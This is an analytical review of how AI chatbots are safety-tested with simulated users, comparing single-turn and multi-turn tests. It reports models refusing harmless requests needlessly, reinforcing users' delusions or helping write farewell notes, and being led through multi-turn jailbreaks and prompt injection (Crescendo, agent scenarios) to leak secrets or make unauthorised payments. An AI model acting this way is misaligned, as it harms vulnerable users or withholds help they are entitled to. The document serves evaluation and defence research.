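In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks and labelled each behaviour desirable or undesirable. For example, when a student asks for help, guiding the student's reasoning is desirable and just completing the task is undesirable. Simulated users from varied backgrounds held 48,540 conversations with ten models, or six per measure for each model.

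The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. The two figures cover different behaviours, some easier to show or avoid than others, so they don't establish that models are better at helping than at avoiding harm. Comparing models on the same measures is safer. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points on avoiding undesirable behaviour but only 15.9 on showing desirable behaviour. A company choosing between models would therefore learn more from the avoidance scores.

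Models did worst on learning, showing the desirable behaviour in 45.9 per cent of evaluations and avoiding the undesirable one in 16.3 per cent. How bad this is depends on the user. A student who lets the model write an essay may learn less, but someone who needs a letter by noon may want the model to write it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed with the benchmark, the user's age group and the weight given to each measure.

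Human experts reviewed some of the automated judge's verdicts, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, which means the judge achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over the 50 per cent agreement expected by chance. If the judge's mistakes were equally likely in both directions, and the reviewed cases were typical, the true figures would be about 78 per cent for desirable behaviour and 55 per cent for avoiding undesirable behaviour.

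ImpactBench has no human users. It measures behavior that other research links to effects on people, and some of these links are stronger than others.

### Simulated users in a mental-health crisis

Researchers now commonly use simulated users to study how chatbots treat people in crisis. In August 2026, researchers at Oxford, University College London and the UK AI Security Institute published an audit in *Nature Medicine* that introduced a framework called SIM-VAIL. According to the University of Oxford, the audit covered 810 conversations between nine models and 30 simulated users and produced more than 90,000 clinical ratings.

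*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, explains that the 30 simulated users each combine one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intentions. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. One intention is to get help with something risky. Conversations last at most ten turns, and an automated judge scores the chatbot on 13 kinds of risk. Clinicians who assessed the same conversations agreed substantially with the judge.

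Concerning behaviour was widespread, though much less so in newer models. It was most common with simulated users with psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also peaked when users wanted the chatbot to glorify an extreme state, become the object of their emotional dependence or help with risky actions. An average over all users would hide these differences. But the totals work out to only three conversations for each pairing of user and model, too few to show how a particular model responds to a particular kind of user.

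Risk often grew gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the user's problem. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer. This goes further than the experiment in which Li and colleagues blanked out earlier replies but left the user's messages as recorded. It is good evidence that early replies affect later exchanges between two models, but it doesn't show whether a person with mania would calm down as readily as a simulated one.

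The University of Oxford warns against reading the results as rates for ordinary use, since SIM-VAIL puts chatbots under deliberate stress.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation on 31 August 2026. Its 157 simulated users, who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, held over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours the judges looked for. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots.

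The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the figure was 69 to 82 per cent. Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so differences between users can't explain the drop. However, the older models were available only through the developer API, so Transluce couldn't test them in the apps that most people had used.

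Newer models almost never endorsed suicide. Many of the remaining problems occurred when a user who had shown signs of personal distress asked for help with a practical task, such as writing a story about suicide or a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, on that distress: "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task."

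Developers have adopted the method too. In 2025, OpenAI typically tested GPT-5.1 on very long recorded conversations in which older models had already behaved badly. It has since added tests with simulated users, including for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August when that model became the default in ChatGPT, gives the percentage of replies that complied with policy. These tests ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting and without the product's other safeguards. The last column comes from OpenAI's fixed self-harm conversations, where only the final reply counts.

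| Model | Mental health, simulated user | Emotional reliance, simulated user | Self-harm, simulated user | Self-harm, fixed conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 | 93.2 |

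In conversations with simulated users, 9.9 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on self-harm were bad, three times the share for the model it replaced. The fixed conversations showed almost no change, so they alone would not have warned OpenAI of the increase.

The warning may have been false, though. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on self-harm when it tried the new model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users might press harder than real people do, or the live trial might have been too small to detect a change in rare conversations.

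### Refusing, then reconsidering

A responsive user can also expose needless caution. In *SAGE*, the Llama 2 models produced the least harmful content but also refused the most. Jindal and colleagues combined harm and refusal into one score by multiplying the share of conversations without harm by the share without a refusal. A model that is harmful in 5 per cent of conversations and refuses in 60 per cent scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, while one that is harmful in 20 per cent and refuses in 5 per cent scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Many developers would still prefer the first model if the harm were severe.

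Counting refusals does not distinguish a model that reconsiders after an explanation from one that never does. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CarryOnBench, to tell them apart. It has 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course.

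The simulated user has seven possible moves. Three clarify the purpose, two challenge the refusal without adding anything, and two are fillers such as "I see, okay". The researchers fixed the order of moves in advance, and Gemini 3 Flash worded each one to fit the conversation so far. Every target model therefore faced the same sequence of moves, which removes a source of noise found in freer simulators. But the simulated user can't answer a model's question when its next move is to push back. Annotators rated 82.1 per cent of the user's messages as natural.

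For each request, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. A model's helpfulness is the percentage of these items it provides at any point in the conversation. A separate judge rates the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, and the conversation's harmfulness is the highest rating any reply receives.

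| Model | Helpfulness of first reply | Purpose stated at the start | After clarification | Follow-ups without clarification | Harmfulness: first reply, then after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 1.4, 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 1.5, 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.3% | 56.8% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 1.5, 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 48.6% | 1.5, 2.8 |

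The models gave much more information once the prompt included the purpose, so they clearly could have offered more in their first replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B look identical on the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed how they differed after clarification. Qwen then gave far more of the useful information than Claude Haiku, but its harmfulness also came close to the threshold.

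Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist after clarification than when they had the purpose from the start. This is partly because a conversation gives a model several replies in which to cover the checklist, while the comparison gives it one. The column without clarification is a better control. GPT-5-mini reached 48.6 per cent when the user merely persisted and 74.8 per cent when the user explained, so the explanation itself made a large difference. The harmfulness scores also rise partly because the worst of several replies is usually worse than a single reply.

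The models that refused most firmly at first ended up about as harmful as the others. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an initial refusal gives no lasting safety advantage. This conclusion applies to their simulated users, who are all honest. Someone with bad intentions could also mention a marketing course, and the target model has no way to check. A developer who trained a model to do well on CarryOnBench would need a second test, with users who lie, to find out how much the extra helpfulness increased the risk of misuse.

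A newer model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Which harms need several turns

Some harms are complete in one reply, such as approving a dangerous dose or advising someone in a psychiatric emergency to wait for a routine appointment. *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested for the second error with 112 written cases and no conversation. Weilnhammer also led the SIM-VAIL study, so the team knew about responsive testing when it chose a fixed test.

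A model can also help with a farewell note in one reply, but the signs of danger may be several messages earlier. A fixed transcript can include those messages, so the test needs several turns but not a user who responds to the model.

Gradual agreement takes at least two replies, because the model has to state one position before it can shift to another. A script written in advance can push against the model's first answer, but it can't build on whatever the model has just conceded, as a simulated user can.

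A single prompt is enough to catch a model endorsing a user's delusion in its first reply. But delusions can also be reinforced in a loop in which the user becomes more certain, the model builds on that certainty, and the user goes further. Studying that loop requires a tester whose messages change in response to the model's replies.

Dependence takes the longest to appear because it develops over many conversations. A single reply can encourage it, for example by suggesting that the user talk to the chatbot instead of a friend, and tests of emotional reliance check for such replies. In a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin describes users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, sometimes without any reply that looks unsafe. SIM-VAIL's conversations stop after ten turns, and Transluce's average about 20 messages. The warning signs Morrin lists, such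 as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, mostly occur outside the chat, and a simulated user will mention them only if its brief includes them.

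## Experiments that run the same models both ways

Fixed benchmarks and responsive testers usually differ in topic, difficulty and judge, as well as in whether the tester responds to the model's answers. Some researchers reduce these differences by giving the same models both kinds of test. They mostly find more failures when the tester has more turns. But more turns also give the tester more attempts, and most of these studies don't separate the effect of responding from the effect of extra attempts.

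### Human testers in 2024

By 2024, researchers had trained several models to resist attacks, and standard automated attacks rarely succeeded against some of them. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether these defences also held against human attackers in longer conversations.

"LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet" tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Six automated attacks tried each request in a single message. Experienced human testers tried the same requests through a chat window, with 30 minutes per request and no limit on the number of messages. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and if a reviewer rejected the result, a third did the same.

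| Defence | Requests broken by at least one of six automated attacks | Requests broken by human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

The zero for Cygnet comes from the paper that introduced the model, while the other automated figures come from the team's own tests, so the Cygnet figure is less comparable with the human result.

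The study showed that developers could not rely on a low single-turn attack success rate, but it could not show how much the extra turns mattered. The human testers also differed from the automated attacks in skill and time. Some differences favoured the automated attacks, two of which could use the model's weights. About 92 per cent of the human testers' successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn, but nobody asked the testers to try with only one, so some of those attacks might also have worked that way. Li and colleagues suggest that experiment for future work and warn against treating their figures as a one-to-one comparison.

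*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) made a closer comparison by putting automated attacks into both single-turn and multi-turn form. Some models were clearly more vulnerable to the single-turn form and others to the multi-turn form. Each prompt ran only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The largest recent comparison is Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, in which Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and the report directs readers to the company's leaderboard, so Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that standard tests are inadequate.

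Each model received 2,006 fixed single-turn prompts. The multi-turn part, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, consisted of 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Cisco says it used the same test software and sets of prompts for every model.

Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent, and multi-turn rates from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent. For eight models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The table shows those eight and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

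| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
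| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

A company choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used. Nova 2 Lite failed about 12 times as often as GPT-5.4 on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed about three times as often as Nova 2 Lite in the multi-turn test.

Extra turns alone can't explain why Amazon's three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test. A tester with the same goals could first send the single-turn prompt and continue only if it failed, so it should achieve at least as many goals. Cisco's two tests must therefore differ in other ways. The company chose its prompts partly because they were known to succeed often, and the report does not match individual goals between the two tests. It also scores each attack separately, and conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so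 the multi-turn rate is not the share of conversations in which an attack succeeded. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

The comparison between the two Grok settings is cleaner because only the target model's configuration changed. Turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn rate by about 45 points and the single-turn rate by about 10. A single-turn test alone would have shown that reasoning helped but greatly understated the benefit against a persistent attacker.

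Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families. Averaged over all the models, the families' success rates ranged only from 20 to 30 per cent. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the choice of strategy, although even models with low overall attack success rates did noticeably worse against some families.

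Smaller differences between models are less certain. Six of the multi-turn rates are between 11.16 and 13.53 per cent, and with 466 attacks per model the margin of error is about 3 points either way. The true margin may be wider because attacks in the same conversation are not independent. The results are also for the bare models, without the system prompts and filters a finished product would normally have.

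### More rounds and longer conversations

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) kept much more constant. They built 21 scenarios in which an AI agent has a job, such as answering support tickets or rating suppliers, and an attacker controls some of the text it reads. A program checks whether the agent's output breaks a rule, for example by including a code it should never reveal.

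Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. Each pair of models ran each scenario five times, for a total of 945 runs. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see everything from earlier rounds. The target started each round in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so the rounds were more like repeated attempts at a task than turns in a conversation.

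In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers never succeeded in the first round against Opus or GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 1.0 per cent of runs against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9 per cent of runs against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini. Both sets of figures come from the same runs, so the models, scenarios and scoring are identical. Success rates were still rising at round 15, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successful attacks.

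Repetition could explain much of this increase. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini.

*CompanionSafe* varied the length of conversations between AI companions and simulated users who pressed them on a safety issue. The average failure rate across ten models rose each time the conversations got longer.

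| Turns in the conversation | Average failure rate | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80% | 1.24% | 23.18% |
| 3 | 19.71% | 3.50% | 40.49% |
| 5 | 25.08% | 5.09% | 51.30% |
| 7 | 28.14% | 5.39% | 57.91% |

The judge marked a conversation unsafe if the companion showed the harmful behaviour in any reply, so a seven-turn conversation gave the model seven chances to fail. The timing of the failures suggests that the extra chances account for most of the increase. In the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first unsafe reply came on turn one in 16 per cent, turns two or three in 40 per cent, turns four or five in 28 per cent and turns six or seven in 16 per cent.

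These shares imply that the hazard, or the risk of a first failure among conversations that had not yet failed, was about 5 per cent on turn 1, 6 per cent on turns 2 and 3, 5 per cent on turns 4 and 5, and 3 per cent on turns 6 and 7. The average risk therefore did not rise steadily as conversations went on. Its later fall doesn't mean that any particular conversation became safer, because the most vulnerable models and situations tended to fail early, leaving the more robust ones.

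About 5 per cent of the seven-turn conversations failed on the first turn, compared with 10 per cent of the single-turn ones. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one message. If so, the first turn of a long test is not equivalent to a single-turn test, even with the same characters and scenarios.

### Comparisons with equal attempts

A fair comparison between multi-turn and single-turn attacks depends partly on how testers count successes. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if success on any of N turns counts, the single-turn tester should also get N attempts. A multi-turn method that does worse than this is less effective than trying a single-turn attack N times. If only the last turn counts, each conversation is one attempt and can be compared with one single-turn attack. Scoring only the last turn is useful for comparing methods, but it understates the danger to users,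 because a harmful reply on turn three is still harmful even if the model refuses on turn seven.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose their attempt budgets in advance and report results at several budgets, so they can't pick the most favourable budget afterwards.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's responses with one that could not. Both had up to 15 attempts, and the experiment covered three scenarios. The attacker with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and the one without it never succeeded. The 2024 human study and Cisco's comparison don't match the number of attempts in this way, and neither do the comparisons between one round and 15 in *Adaptive Adversaries* or between one turn and seven in *CompanionSafe*.

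This is good evidence that a tester's ability to learn from replies can matter separately from the number of attempts. It covers only three scenarios, and 0 successes in 36 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 per cent, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

Other comparisons with similar numbers of attempts differ on how much extra turns help. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per goal in each format and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. However, a different method wrote the single-turn attacks, so their quality may also have differed. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a trained attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1 per cent with a single message and 77.4 per cent with up to three turns. The single-message attacker could write more, but its messages ended up similarly short.

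An average can also make the effect of extra turns look more general than it is. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed stored attacks against AI agents that could make payments, using nearly equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In one category of attack, unauthorised payments rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In five other categories combined, they rose only from 9 in about 34,500 to 18 in about 32,700. Nearly all the increase came from one technique, so a developer who blocked it could remove most of the difference between the two tests.

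*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the budget and the judge affect multi-turn results. It ran five existing attack methods on four models, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each method first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target model. In a second test, every method had at most ten exchanges and could not restart. The study also rescored the attacks, counting a success only if three different judges agreed.

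The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o.

| Attack method | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranked fourth with the original settings but first once all five methods had the same budget and judges. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes under the smaller budget, so its original score partly reflected how long it was allowed to keep trying. FITD's score depended much less on the budget but much more on a lenient judge. A developer who compared only the published success rates could easily have prepared for the wrong attack.

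*MT-JailBench* provides evidence about the effect of responding to the target model. Two of its five methods, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each new message after reading the model's latest reply, whereas the other three plan their main messages before the conversation starts. Under equal budgets, Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on every model with each of the three judges. All five methods use several turns, so the comparison can't show how much a second or third turn adds to the first.

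The methods differ in other ways too, so Zhang and colleagues also changed one component at a time. Success rates fell substantially when they replaced the part of Crescendo that writes its messages with the equivalent part from other methods. Changing how Crescendo revised failed messages, or how it decided when to retry, had smaller effects. These results suggest that how a tester writes its messages matters a great deal, and reading the replies may be part of the reason.

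### Whether the model weakens or the tester improves

A model may fail more often late in a conversation because the earlier exchanges have made it less careful, or because the tester has learned what to say to a model that is just as careful as before. If the model has become less careful, developers might help by resetting or shortening long conversations. If the tester has learned, a reset would do little because the tester could use that knowledge in a new conversation.

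In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed three open models for up to 51 replies. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and the other about weapons. Another model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every message as safe or unsafe.

| Reply | Safe replies, range across models and requests |
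|---|---|
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

The first two rows come from a thorough search of short conversations. At every step, the target model and the simulated user each wrote two alternative messages, and the researchers followed every branch. Following every branch would have been impossible for 51 replies, so they sampled 2,500 long conversations for each model and request.

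Unlike the *CompanionSafe* figures, which count any failure so far, these figures give the share of replies that are safe at a particular point, so they don't fall merely because a longer conversation has more replies to judge. They can still fall without the model becoming steadily weaker, because the test continued after the first unsafe reply and a conversation that had gone wrong could stay unsafe. For example, if each safe conversation had a constant 2 per cent risk of going wrong at each reply, and none recovered, only 36 per cent would still be safe at the 51st reply.

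A constant risk per reply explains the early decline less well. On the weapons request, all 60 first replies in the short conversations were safe (20 from each model), but 39 to 48 per cent of sixth replies were unsafe. A constant risk high enough to produce that result would also have made five or six of the first replies unsafe. Something about the conversation must have raised the risk after the first reply.

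Salmani and Lewis also labelled the simulated user's messages to see whether the tester was becoming more aggressive. In one set of long conversations, a growing share of these messages looked safe while the target model's replies became less safe. An increase in openly harmful requests therefore doesn't explain the decline. But a tester can still pursue a harmful goal with a message that looks harmless on its own, by referring to something said earlier, so the labels don't show whether the tester was becoming more effective. Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have isolated the cause.

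In the SIM-VAIL experiment, replacing one early reply made later exchanges safer, which gives some support to the idea that conversation history affects the target model's behavior. However, the simulated user could also react to the new reply, so both sides of the conversation may have changed. Prefix replay could better separate the effect of the history from the effect of the user's new messages by sending the target model the same message after a short history and after a long one.

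A longer history doesn't always make a model more vulnerable. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues varied whether the target could remember the attacker's earlier attempts. The attacker succeeded in 17 of 54 runs when the target could remember them and in 31 of 54 when it couldn't. With instructions rewritten for a continuing conversation, the attacker succeeded in only 8 of 54.

The target may have found it easier to recognise an attack when it could see the previous ones, but the histories in the Salmani and Lewis study often included the model's own unsafe replies. Whether a long history helps or harms a model may therefore depend on whether it has mostly refused or complied. A developer who resets every long conversation could remove harmful precedents in some cases and useful warnings in others.

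### Agreement on rates and on rankings

A developer who wants to know how often a model will fail needs a short test to give about the same failure rate as a long one, but a customer choosing the safer of two models only needs both tests to rank them in the same order. The studies give little reason to expect similar rates, because the differences are often large and either test can give the higher rate. The evidence on whether the rankings match is more mixed.

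In *CompanionSafe*, the rank correlation between the one-turn and seven-turn results was 0.88. The same five models were safest at both lengths, but the correlation within that group was only 0.10. MiniMax-M3 had the second-lowest failure rate at one turn, 2.63 per cent, but its rate rose to 18.45 per cent at seven turns, which put it in fifth place. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher rate than MiniMax-M3 at one turn, 3.49 per cent, but rose to only 8.12 per cent at seven.

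In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with scripted conversations. Their benchmark covers situations such as meeting an online contact in person or spending family money on livestream gifts. It has 715 single-turn items and 100 four-turn scripts, and a judge model scores each reply or whole conversation from −2 (clearly helps with something risky) to 2 (safe and helpful).

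Across 13 open models, the rank correlation between the single-message and conversation parts was 0.732. Much of this agreement came from four models that ranked in the bottom four on both. Among the other nine, the correlation was only 0.20. InternLM2.5-20B ranked first on single messages and third on conversations, while GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

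These changes don't show the effect of a responsive tester, because the four user messages are the same whatever the model says. The two parts also use different items. On the four-turn scripts, most of Wang and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about a quarter of a point either side of the model's score, so some of the middle places could change with another set of scripts. GLM-4-32B's lead over InternLM2.5-20B is less likely to be due to chance, because its interval on the scripts (1.06 to 1.54) lies entirely above that model's (0.38 to 0.91).

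The judge also affects the rates more clearly than the rankings. A human annotator and the judge model gave the same score to 73 per cent of the 150 replies and conversations they both assessed. In 38 of the 40 disagreements, the judge gave the lower score. The judge probably made the models look less safe than a human would have, but this would not change their ranking if it was equally strict with all of them.

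A large difference between models sometimes remains when the method changes. In *MT-JailBench*, GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four target models under all five methods, with both the larger and the smaller budget, but its rate varied from 15 to 81 per cent. A developer could have learned from any one of those tests that GPT-5 was the hardest of the four to attack, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

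The choice of scenarios can change a ranking even when the tester and budget stay the same. In repeat runs of *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 runs and Gemini in 3. In a scenario about reviewing a research paper, the attacker never succeeded against Opus but succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 runs. In an earlier summary, Jain and colleagues put the agreement between the rankings in different scenarios at 0.21, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A single-turn test and a multi-turn test with different mixes of these scenarios could therefore rank the models differently even if the number of turns had no effect.

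Turning successful attacks into a fixed test can also change the ranking. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful runs and replayed them without letting the attacker respond. The replays succeeded 67 per cent of the time against the model that the attacker had beaten, but only 12 per cent of the time against the other two. A benchmark made from attacks on one model would therefore tend to make that model look worse than the others. Attacks on all the models would give a fairer comparison, though newer models would still have the kind of advantage that GPT-6 Astra had on OpenAI's fixed prompts.

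A single-turn test will often be enough for a customer choosing between a very weak model and a strong one. It is much less reliable for choosing among the strongest models, which is the decision most large customers face.

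## Studies that check simulated users against real people

Tests with simulated users could help large customers choose among the strongest models, but only if the models would behave much the same with people. A simulated user can match people in wording, by writing the kind of messages they write. It can also match them in outcomes, so that the target model succeeds and fails about as often as it does with people. Wording is easier to check because researchers can just compare transcripts, but a developer who wants to know how a model will do in real use needs matching outcomes. A simulator can match people in one of these ways and not the other. For example, a message full of typing mistakes looks human but may still give the model every fact it needs, which could make the model succeed more often than it would with people.

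### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three models on their own, with people and with simulated users. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

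The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

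| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the best course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

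Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants chose among these little better than chance, as 38.7 per cent of the conditions on their final lists were correct. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants then listed one.

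The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' replies mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only roughly a third of participants named one. Most safety tests with simulated users score only the replies, so they can miss harm that occurs because a person misunderstands or ignores good advice.

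The 94.9 per cent average for the models alone was not a realistic forecast, because no patient writes out a complete case description. The comparison with the control group is fairer, since both groups had the same information and task. But the participants were paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

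### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a test without human participants could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60 per cent needed to pass, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent on the scenarios.

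To simulate patients, the researchers gave a language model a scenario and told it to consult one of the three target models before answering the same questions. They ran each combination of scenario and target model ten times, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and choosing the best course of action in 57.3 per cent.

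The simulated patients also varied far less than real people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas people given the same combination disagreed with one another.

To see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line to the simulated and human scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, with margins of error between 0.25 and 0.38.

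These slopes make the simulation look slightly worse than it was. If simulated scores are nearly all 0 or 100 and human scores run from 20 to 70, the slope can't exceed 0.5 even if the simulation sorts the scenarios perfectly into hard and easy. That limit doesn't explain the results for medical conditions, where the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. The simulated scores there gave essentially no information about which scenarios people would find difficult, though the margins of error are wide there too, with only ten scenarios per model.

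### Newer models, but no people

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would also do better. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with people using current models.

Later studies have tested newer models without human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. They answered correctly 63.6 per cent of the time when the prompts resembled exam questions and 70.1 per cent when the wording was closer to a patient's. An exam format can therefore also make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of what happened in Oxford. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage,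 and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three recent models on questions about breathing problems. All three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was, and according to the study, the results do not establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

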